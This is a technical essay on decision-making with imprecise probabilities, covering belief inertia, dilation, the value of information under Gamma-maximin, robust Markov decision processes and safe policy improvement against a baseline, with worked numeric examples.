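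The choice of $s$ is harder to defend when the agent already knows something about the risk. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes from a reliability example that a model with $s = 2$ learns too fast from zero counts. Suppose engineers believe that the chance of a failure is at most 1 in 1,000. With $s = 2$, eight trials without a failure lower this bound to 1 in 5,000, although eight safe trials are almost no evidence about so rare an event. The paper recommends a range of values for $s$, and a cautious agent that has seen no failures would use the largest. In Walley's original model, raising $s$ from 2 to 10 would increase the number of failure-free trials the machine needs from 2,001 to 10,001.

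With a range for $s$, surprising data can widen the interval. Suppose an agent's prior bounds on the chance of success are 0.1 and 0.2, and $s$ runs from 1 to 10. After two successes in ten trials, the interval narrows to between 0.15 and 0.2. After eight successes in ten, it widens to between 0.45 and about 0.75. This widening seems right, because the agent has learned that its earlier bounds were probably wrong.

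These figures all assume the chance of success stays constant. In the interval bandit, where an adversary could change the odds before every round, no number of trials would have helped.

### Belief inertia

An agent that starts with the vacuous set and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule learns nothing about which hypothesis is true. Philosophers call this belief inertia. It is unrelated to Bewley's inertia, a preference for the status quo.

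Suppose a machine is either safe or dangerous, and the credal set contains every probability of safety from 0 to 1. The machine then passes a test that a safe machine is 1,000 times more likely to pass, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of safety by 1,000. This raises a probability of one half to 99.9%, but raises one in a billion only to about one in a million. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, the new probability is a continuous function of the old one, and probabilities of 0 and 1 never move, so the set still contains every value from 0 to 1. The lower expectation of running the machine therefore stays at the value of running a dangerous one, however many such tests the machine passes.

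Walley's model avoids this because it gives every prior in its set the weight of only $s$ observations. Its interval for the next outcome also starts at 0 to 1, but the data soon outweigh the priors and the interval narrows. If $s$ could be arbitrarily large, the interval would never narrow.

Walley was not troubled by inertia under the vacuous set. He thought the set suited complete ignorance but had little practical use, and that near-vacuous priors can lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard argues that the vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief. On either view, a designer who wants an agent to learn has to start it with a narrower set. Someone then has to decide, before there are any data, how much evidence it should take to shift the priors.

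Another remedy is to discard distributions that made the evidence very improbable. Suppose the agent keeps a distribution only if the probability it gave to passing the test is at least 5% of the highest probability that any distribution gave. All the remaining distributions then make the machine at least 98% likely to be safe. The driving agent that avoided the hazardous cells built its credal set with a similar cut-off. But the agent may discard the right distribution. If only one machine in 100,000 is safe, a machine that passes the test has about a 1% chance of being safe, but the agent has discarded that distribution and is at least 98% sure the machine is safe.

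Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia could also make an agent's beliefs depend on whether it became aware of a new possibility before or after it got the same evidence. Xu finds this hard to accept. This dependence on order would be awkward in safety work, where engineers often think of a new kind of accident after testing has begun.

### Dilation

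An agent can also start with an exact probability and end up with a wide interval whatever it observes. The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates it with a two-coin example in which a probability of one half widens to the whole range from 0 to 1.

In a slightly milder version, one coin is fair and the other lands heads with an unknown chance $b$ between 0.1 and 0.9. The chance that the two tosses match is $\tfrac12 b + \tfrac12(1-b)$, which is one half whatever $b$ is. Once the agent sees that the fair coin landed heads, the chance of a match becomes $b$, because the coins match only if the other one did too. If the fair coin had landed tails, the chance would be $1-b$.

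| Chance $b$ that the other coin lands heads | Match, before looking | Match, if the fair coin shows heads | Match, if the fair coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Either way, the interval widens from exactly 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.9. The philosopher Roger White uses a similar case to argue that imprecise probabilities are defective. He argues that if you know you will have the wide interval whatever you see, you should have it already.

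The usual reply is that the agent's beliefs after heads and after tails differ, even though the two intervals are the same. In the table, the distributions that make a match likely after heads make it unlikely after tails. The agent was also uncertain before looking, because the chance that the fair coin lands heads and the coins match is $b/2$, which could be anything from 0.05 to 0.45. The uncertainty about $b$ cancels out only in the total chance of a match. This is a good defence of the agent's beliefs, but Gamma-maximin uses only the lowest expectation, so dilation can still change what the agent does.

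Seidenfeld and Wasserman also proved that dilation can occur only if the credal set contains a distribution under which the event and the observation are independent, as *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) reports. In the coin example, that is the distribution with $b = 0.5$. If safe machines pass a certain test more often than dangerous ones under every distribution in the credal set, the test can't dilate the probability of safety. Designers therefore need to worry about dilation mainly when an agent doesn't know whether an observation makes the event more or less likely.

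### Paying to avoid free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with exact probabilities never lowers its expected utility by accepting free information before a decision. Bradley and Steele (2016) give an example in *Can free evidence be bad?*. A fair coin selects one of two urns, one full of black marbles and the other of white. A bet wins 3 if a marble drawn from the selected urn is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without information about the urn, the bet has an expected gain of 1. An agent that first learns which urn the coin selected will bet only if it is the black one, which raises its expected gain to 1.5.

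In the next version of the example, each urn holds ten marbles and ten of the twenty are black, but nobody knows how the black marbles are divided between the urns. Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of drawing black is still one half, so the bet is still worth 1. Once it learns, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value lies between −1 and 3. A Gamma-maximin agent then declines the bet and gets 0, whichever urn it is, so learning more stops it from acting. Because it can foresee this, it will pay any amount below 1 to avoid being told which urn was selected.

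Good's theorem implies that learning is better under each distribution in the set only if that distribution alone guides the later decision. Bradley and Steele explain this by treating the set as a committee. One member is sure that the first urn is all black, and another that it is all white. Each would welcome the information if it could make the later decision alone. But the committee decides by the lowest expectation and will decline the bet whatever it learns, so every member would rather bet now.

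A more successful reply is that the agent should choose a complete plan in advance. Before it learns anything, it can compare four plans:

| Plan | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on either urn | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only on the first urn | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bet only on the second urn | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |

Gamma-maximin selects the first plan, so the agent no longer has a reason to pay to avoid learning. More generally, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) proves that free information never has negative value for a Gamma-maximin agent that compares whole plans, if it may ignore what it learns. Without that option, the result can fail. In the paper's counterexample, the agent has to respond differently to two signals, and the best lower expectation it can secure falls from 0 to −0.5.

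But planning helps only if the agent keeps to the plan. After it learns which urn the coin selected, the bet has a lower expectation of −1, and an agent that recalculates will back out. Bradley and Steele compare such an agent to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would otherwise jump overboard when he heard the sirens. Designers can more easily hold a program to its plan, either by storing the plan or by using the infra-Bayesian update, which keeps later calculations consistent with the plan. They then have to accept that the agent will sometimes take an action whose worst case looks bad at the time.

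Bradley and Steele prefer to change the decision rule. They prove that maximality never requires an agent to pay to avoid free information. Under any given distribution, the agent does best after learning if it then makes the choice that is best under that distribution. By Good's theorem, learning and then choosing this way is at least as good as not learning, so the agent can't be sure that learning is worse. But maximality still permits the agent to pay to avoid the information, and an agent that learns which urn it is may still decline the bet.

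One could also change how the agent updates. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* compares three update rules and shows that Dempster's rule and the geometric rule always give intervals that lie inside those given by the standard rule, which applies Bayes' rule to every distribution. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as one reason to explore update rules that can make intervals narrower. Bradley and Steele don't think dilation is a good reason to abandon the standard rule, and the two-coin example supports their view. Once the fair coin has landed heads, the chance of a match is the unknown chance $b$. An agent that still put it at one half would readily bet against somebody who knew $b$, and would lose on average.

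### What information is worth over a credal set

Iskandar distinguishes two quantities that people could easily confuse. One is the value of information to an agent that follows a particular decision rule. For Gamma-maximin and perfect information, it is the increase in the lower expectation that the agent can secure:

$$\min_{p \in C} E_p\Big[\max_{a \in A} u_a\Big] - \max_{a \in A}\ \min_{p \in C} E_p[u_a].$$

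The other is a range. An analyst calculates the ordinary value of information separately under each distribution,

$$E_p\Big[\max_{a \in A} u_a\Big] - \max_{a \in A} E_p[u_a],$$

and reports the lowest and highest results. The range shows how much a conventional answer depends on the choice of distribution, but it isn't a rule for making decisions.

The Gamma-maximin value of information can be higher than its ordinary value under any distribution in the credal set. In Iskandar's example, the agent knows nothing about which of two states is true. One action gains 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, and the other action does the reverse. With perfect information the agent always gains 1. Without it, each action has a lower expectation of −1, so the information is worth 2. But if the first state has probability $x$, the ordinary value is $1 - |2x - 1|$, which is never above 1. The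 results differ because Gamma-maximin uses a different worst distribution for each action, and no single distribution makes both actions lose 1.

If the agent can toss a coin between the actions, it secures 0 without any information, and the value of the information falls to 1. Iskandar leaves randomisation out because people who choose medical treatments often can't use it.

Elga's two bets show how this affects an idle agent that may take at most one of them. With perfect information, the agent always picks the winning bet and gains 15. Without it, the agent follows Gamma-maximin and does nothing, so the information is worth 15. For a Bayesian who uses a single distribution from the set, the information is worth between 2.5 and 12.5. The cautious agent would pay more than any of these Bayesians because it gains nothing from the bets until it knows which one will win. If it could take both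 bets, it would be certain to gain 5 without the information, which would then be worth only 10.

Iskandar's main application is a model of chemotherapy that compares standard care with a more expensive treatment that reduces side effects. He combines three estimates of how well the treatment works with two estimates of the risk that a patient with side effects will need hospital care, and two of the risk of dying there. This gives 12 distributions, and the credal set contains all their weighted averages. The values of perfect information, per patient, are as follows:

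| Calculation | Value |
|---|---|
| Under the reference distribution | £329 |
| Lowest in the credal set | £84 |
| Highest among the 12 distributions | £349 |
| Highest in the credal set | £514 |
| Gamma-maximin | £189 |

The value is highest when two of the 12 distributions are mixed so that the treatments are equally good. An analyst who checked only the original 12 would underestimate this maximum by about a third. Within the set, the new treatment is better by about £150 per patient under the reference distribution, but standard care is better under the most conservative estimates of the new treatment's effect.

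Information that removed all the uncertainty would be worth buying at £50 per patient under every distribution in the set, and at £800 under none. At £250, it would be worth buying under the reference distribution but not under some of the others, and a Gamma-maximin agent would decline it. A real trial removes only some of the uncertainty. Under the reference distribution, a trial with 150 patients in each group is worth £243 per patient, and one with 20 in each group is worth £97.

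### Experiments that can do harm

Iskandar subtracts a fixed cost for running a study, which suits a clinical trial with a known budget but not an experiment that might destroy something. The machine described earlier gains 1 when it works and loses 1,000 when it fails. If the only way to test it is to use it, the first trial has a lower expectation of −1,000, because Walley's model allows any probability of failure between 0 and 1. Planning further ahead doesn't help, since the set contains a distribution under which the machine always fails. The agent won't run the machine until it has seen 2,001 successful trials, so it never carries out the first.

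An agent with a narrower set may be willing to experiment. Suppose a machine is either safe or will cause a disaster that costs $D$ the first time anyone uses it, and let $q$ be the highest probability of disaster in the credal set. If the machine is safe, the agent finds this out on the first use and gains a total of $V$ over the machine's lifetime. The lower expectation of trying it is $(1-q)V - qD$, so the agent tries it only if

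$$q < \frac{V}{V+D}.$$

If $V$ is 1,000 and $D$ is a million, $q$ has to be below about 0.1%. Minimax regret would again only roughly double this threshold. Maximality would permit the experiment whenever the set contained at least one distribution with a probability of disaster below 0.1%, even if disaster were almost certain under others.

Refusing is often sensible. If the true probability of disaster is 1%, trying the machine loses about 9,000 on average, and a Bayesian who knew this would refuse too. Refusing is a mistake when the true probability is far lower and the agent has no safe way to learn that.

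The best solution is usually a safer experiment. If a small-scale test would reveal the same thing and could lose at most 10, the agent would run it as long as $q$ was below about 99%. The producer's trial of the wine in one town is such a test. But a small test narrows the credal set only if the agent knows how its results relate to the full-scale action. A machine may behave well in a simulator and badly outside it, so an agent with Knightian uncertainty about the connection may learn nothing useful from a thousand successful simulations.

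An agent can also have reason to experiment if doing nothing is dangerous too. The trap bandit is an extreme case because the agent had no option except to experiment. A doctor whose patient will probably die without treatment has a similar reason to try an unproven drug, because the worst result of the experiment is no worse than the result of waiting.

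## Long plans and comparison with a baseline policy

Evidence that is good enough to justify one action may be too weak to justify a hundred in a row. Each step gives the model another chance to be wrong, so an agent that assumes the worst can refuse a long plan even though it would accept each step on its own. Some of this caution is sensible, but some comes from treating one shared uncertainty as many separate ones. An agent can often avoid the second kind by comparing a new policy with the one already in use.

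### How errors add up over a plan

Under the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, the guaranteed chance of success over $n$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% after 100 steps and under 1% after 500. To guarantee a 99% chance of success over 1,000 steps, engineers would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

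Suppose a plan earns 1 per step if the model is right throughout, but a single error could turn the whole plan into a loss of 50.

| Steps | Guaranteed chance of no error | Lower expectation of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 4.3 |
| 50 | 61% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 4.9 |
| 200 | 13% | −16.5 |
| 500 | 0.7% | −46.4 |

A Gamma-maximin agent that could choose the task's length would stop after about 50 steps. If the task can't be cut short and takes more than 124 steps, the agent does nothing.

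The bound depends on how the errors are related. It holds if the chance of an error at each step is at most $\varepsilon$, given that the model has been right so far. If engineers know only that each step taken alone has an error chance of at most 1%, the errors might all fall in different runs of the plan, so the guarantee weakens to $1 - n\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at 100 steps. If the errors all have one cause, so that the model is either right at every step or wrong at every step, and the chance that it is wrong is at most 1%, the guarantee is 99% however long the plan is. Engineers who know about the common cause but still compound the risk step by step will reject long plans unnecessarily.

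### Robust Markov decision processes

Researchers usually study worst-case planning over many steps with robust Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In the robust version, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities $P$ lie in some set $\mathcal{P}$, and it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the best worst-case return $V$:

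$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ V(\pi, P).$$

This is Gamma-maximin applied to whole policies. The idea dates from the 1970s and grew into an active field after Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published papers on it in 2005.

Most of this work assumes that $\mathcal{P}$ is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities in one state place no restriction on the probabilities in any other. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains why the assumption is so convenient. Once the agent has fixed a policy, the imaginary opponent faces a Markov decision process too, in which its "actions" are transition probabilities. The opponent can pick the worst probabilities in each state separately, just as an ordinary planner can pick the best action in each state separately. The worst-case value $v(s)$ of each state then satisfies

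$$v(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step. A computer can solve this equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

The drawback of this convenience is that the set can include probability distributions that nobody considers possible. Suppose a sailing drone has to cross a lake and come back. On each leg, the wind blows from the west with the same unknown probability $p$, between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise from the east. The drone needs a west wind to cross and an east wind to return, so the trip succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at least 0.16. If success adds 10 units of utility and an attempt subtracts 1, the lower expectation of trying is 0.6 and the drone should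 go.

A rectangular set also allows a west wind to have a probability of 0.2 on the way out and 0.8 on the way back. Such a change in climate during the trip is implausible, but allowing it reduces the guaranteed chance of success to $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. The lower expectation is then −0.6, and the drone stays at home. The effect compounds in longer plans. Over ten legs in alternating directions, the rectangular set makes the guaranteed chance of success about a thousand times smaller. If the drone needed a west wind on every leg, rectangularity would make no difference, because the worst probability would be 0.2 each time.

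Ordinary statistical methods produce shared uncertainty of this kind. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives shared parameters and likelihood-based confidence regions as examples. Such a region allows the model to be far from the best estimate in some states only if it is close in others. The smallest rectangular set containing the region allows every state to reach its own extreme at the same time. With 100 equally important states and a roughly spherical region, the total error can be about ten times as large in the rectangular set as in the original region.

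### What shared uncertainty gains and costs

An agent that tracks shared uncertainty can use one state as a hedge against another. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an unknown $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent is equally likely to start in either of two states. In one state, its best action earns $1-p$ on average. In the other, it can decline a gamble and earn 0, or accept it and earn $2p-1$ on average.

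An agent that knows it faces the gamble declines, because $p$ might be 0. But if it plans from the start to decline, its guaranteed payoff is zero, because $p$ might be 1 and then the other state pays nothing either. If it accepts the gamble half the time, it earns 0.25 on average whatever $p$ is. With a rectangular set, the opponent can use $p = 1$ in one state and $p = 0$ in the other, so accepting half the time no longer guarantees 0.25, and the agent always declines.

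The example also shows why these problems are hard to solve. The best choice in a state depends on where the agent might have started, so a planner can't work backwards one state at a time. Grand-Clément proves that for general convex sets, even evaluating the worst case of a single fixed policy is NP-hard. In the proof, only one state carries a reward, and the opponent tries to keep the agent away from it for as long as possible. The longest delay is a tour that visits every other state exactly once, and no known method can quickly decide whether an arbitrary network contains such a tour. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives this kind of hardness as the reason researchers commonly use rectangular sets. A slightly looser assumption is unlikely to keep all the advantages of rectangularity, which Grand-Clément shows is, in a certain sense,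 the weakest assumption that provides them.

Rectangular sets can also take away an agent's reason to learn. If the set is convex as well as rectangular, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the agent can't improve its guarantee by remembering what happened. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, without knowing which one always leads to a reward of 1 and which one never does. It can try one at random and then stick with whichever works, which guarantees a return of about 4.3 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent that ignores the past can guarantee only about 2.4, by tossing a coin every time. Making the set of transition probabilities convex adds the possibility that each action succeeds at random half of the time. In that case the agent has nothing to learn, so no policy can guarantee more than about 2.4.

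### Permissive rules in decision trees

The permissive rules also give an agent less guidance when uncertainties are separate. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, applied several decision rules to decision trees, which set out choices and chance events in the order they occur. One tree offers twelve plans and contains an unknown probability, between 0.25 and 0.75, in eight places. They first required the probability to be the same in all eight places, then let it vary separately in each.

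| Rule | Plans permitted with one shared probability | Plans permitted with eight separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 7 | 11 |
| Maximality | 5 | 11 |
| E-admissibility | 3 | 11 |

The number of plans is the main obstacle to computing these rules. If an agent chooses between two actions after seeing one of 16 possible observations, it has 65,536 possible plans for that single decision. Working backwards from the last decision can help, because the agent discards poor partial plans early. Under maximality and E-admissibility, this gives the same plans as comparing all complete plans at the start.

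E-admissibility can be tested with one optimisation problem per plan, although it looks like the hardest rule to compute because it refers to individual distributions in the credal set. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) shows how to search the set, without listing its corners, for a distribution that makes the plan at least as good as every rival. Maximality needs a comparison for each pair of plans.

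This made a practical difference in the 2010 experiments, where a farmer tests a pig for a disease every month and decides after each of three tests whether to inject it with a drug. The only imprecise probability is the chance that the pig is ill at the start.

| Rule | Plans kept if the chance is 10% to 20% | Time | Plans kept if the chance is 0% to 50% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | 1 | 10 s | 1 | 16 s |
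| Interval dominance | 16 | 90 s | Did not finish | – |
| Maximality | 2 | 18 s | Did not finish | – |
| E-admissibility | 2 | 24 s | 7 | 585 s |

These times come from an old desktop computer, but the pattern would still matter on a faster one. With a wider interval, more plans remain at every stage, and the planner has to keep all of them as it works back to the start. If a system switches to a backup whenever a calculation takes too long, wide uncertainty could therefore cause inaction even under a permissive rule.

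Gamma-maximin was fast in these experiments because it keeps only one partial plan at each stage, but this can produce a much worse plan. In a military planning problem with eleven yes-or-no decisions, Kikuti and colleagues applied the rule to one decision at a time. The resulting plan took seven of the eleven actions and had a lower expectation of about −55. The only E-admissible plan took ten actions and had a lower expectation of about 69. A Gamma-maximin agent that compared complete plans would have preferred the plan with ten actions, so the rule left out three of them because of the step-by-step calculation rather than caution.

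### Comparing policies under the same distribution

An AI system would often replace an existing policy, such as a company's current way of setting prices. The designer then needs to know only whether the new policy is better than the old one, and many of the unknown factors will affect both in the same way.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) show how much this can matter in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. In their example, a new policy earns 1 more than the existing baseline policy in a state the designers understand well. Both policies then enter a state the designers understand poorly, where they take the same action and either gain or lose 10.

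| | Favourable model | Unfavourable model |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

A standard test accepts a new policy only if its worst possible return is at least as high as the baseline's best possible return. Here the new policy's worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is 10, so the test rejects the new policy even though its return is higher by exactly 1 in every case. The baseline would also fail this test if compared with itself.

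The standard test resembles interval dominance, because it takes the two returns from different distributions. Maximality compares them under the same distribution, as Petrik and colleagues do. For any two policies $a$ and $b$,

$$\underline{E}(u_a - u_b)\ \ge\ \underline{E}(u_a) - \overline{E}(u_b).$$

In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is −19.

This comparison can remove much of the penalty for long plans. Suppose the plan that earns 1 per step is already in use for a task of 200 steps, and a new policy would earn 1.1 per step. At an error rate of 1% per step, the new policy's lower expectation is about −14, so Gamma-maximin favors doing nothing. But suppose an error would lead to a loss of 50 under either policy. The new policy is then better by 20 if there is no error and equal if there is one, so the lower expectation of the difference is about 2.7, and it stays above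 zero however many steps the task has.

### Safe policy improvement

Petrik and colleagues turn this comparison into a method for finding new policies. If $\pi_B$ is the baseline, their method looks for the policy that attains

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \big(V(\pi, P) - V(\pi_B, P)\big).$$

The baseline scores 0, so the best score can't be negative. So if the true model is in the set, the chosen policy will do at least as well as the baseline. Researchers call this safe policy improvement. Petrik and colleagues describe their method as minimising regret, but they measure regret only against the baseline, whereas minimax regret measures it against the best available alternative.

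The method can change a policy in some states and keep it unchanged in others. Suppose a website serves ten equally common kinds of customer. For six of them, a new offer would earn between 0.5 and 1.5 more than the current one. For the other four, the difference could be from −3 to 5. If the company must replace the offer for everyone or for no one, the worst case is an average loss of 0.9 per customer, so it keeps the current offer. If it can decide separately for each kind of customer, it makes the new offer only to the six and gains an average of at least 0.3 across all customers.

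Randomising can help here too. In one of the paper's examples, one action improves on the baseline by 1 under the first model and by nothing under the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement on its own, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5 under either model.

Finding the best policy in this sense is NP-hard, even when the set is rectangular. The opponent has to choose a single model that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. Both policies may visit the same state, so the opponent can't choose the model at each state separately. The problem becomes easy if the designers know exactly what happens when they follow the baseline, because the baseline's return is then a constant and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust Markov decision process.

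Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximate algorithm that treats the effects of the baseline's actions as known exactly. This is reasonable if the data come from years of running the baseline. Otherwise, the true model may lie outside the reduced set, and the new policy could be worse than the baseline.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated website with 36 states, where actions move customers between stages of a visit and levels of satisfaction. With little data, a planner that treated the estimated model as correct could do much worse than the baseline. The approximate algorithm improved on the baseline and did clearly better than the standard test, which keeps the baseline in every state if the new policy fails. This result is especially encouraging because the data came from random actions and the algorithm had no special knowledge of the baseline. In a second test, on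 buying and selling electricity with a battery, the algorithm did best in most cases. The physics of the battery was known and only prices were uncertain, so most errors affected both policies alike.

The experiments measure average improvement over 40 runs for the website and only five for the battery. They don't measure how often each method kept the baseline, so they don't show which method does nothing more often.

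### When the baseline is no help

The method keeps the baseline wherever there is little data, which in a large problem is almost everywhere. Petrik and colleagues give a formula for how far the estimated transition probabilities might be from the true ones. For a problem with 36 states and four actions, at 95% confidence, the formula excludes no transition probabilities until someone has tried every action at least 17 times in every state. Reducing the possible error in the probability of any event to five percentage points takes about 6,600 tries of each action in each state. If a company's records cover only the baseline's actions, they contain no data on the alternatives, and the method may return the baseline.

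The paper's bound on how far the new policy can fall short of the best possible one grows with the planning horizon, as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent look about 100 steps ahead instead of 10, and makes the bound 100 times as large for the same model errors. The new policy can still never do worse than the baseline, but that is reassuring only if the baseline is good.

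The designer also has to know the baseline. Hospital staff, for example, may follow habits that nobody has written down. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) deals with baselines that have to be estimated from data, which adds another source of error.

A more basic limitation is that "safe" here means only "no worse than before". In the example with returns of −9 and −10, the new policy passes although both might be disastrous. A regulator who wants an absolute limit on harm would have to reject both or accept the new one as the lesser evil.

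The remedy also depends on having a baseline that faces the same dangers as the new policy. If the baseline is the null action, with utility 0 in every state, subtracting it changes nothing and the method reduces to Gamma-maximin over policies. The method therefore helps most when an AI system takes over a risky job that people or machines already do, and it doesn't help a system with no predecessor.
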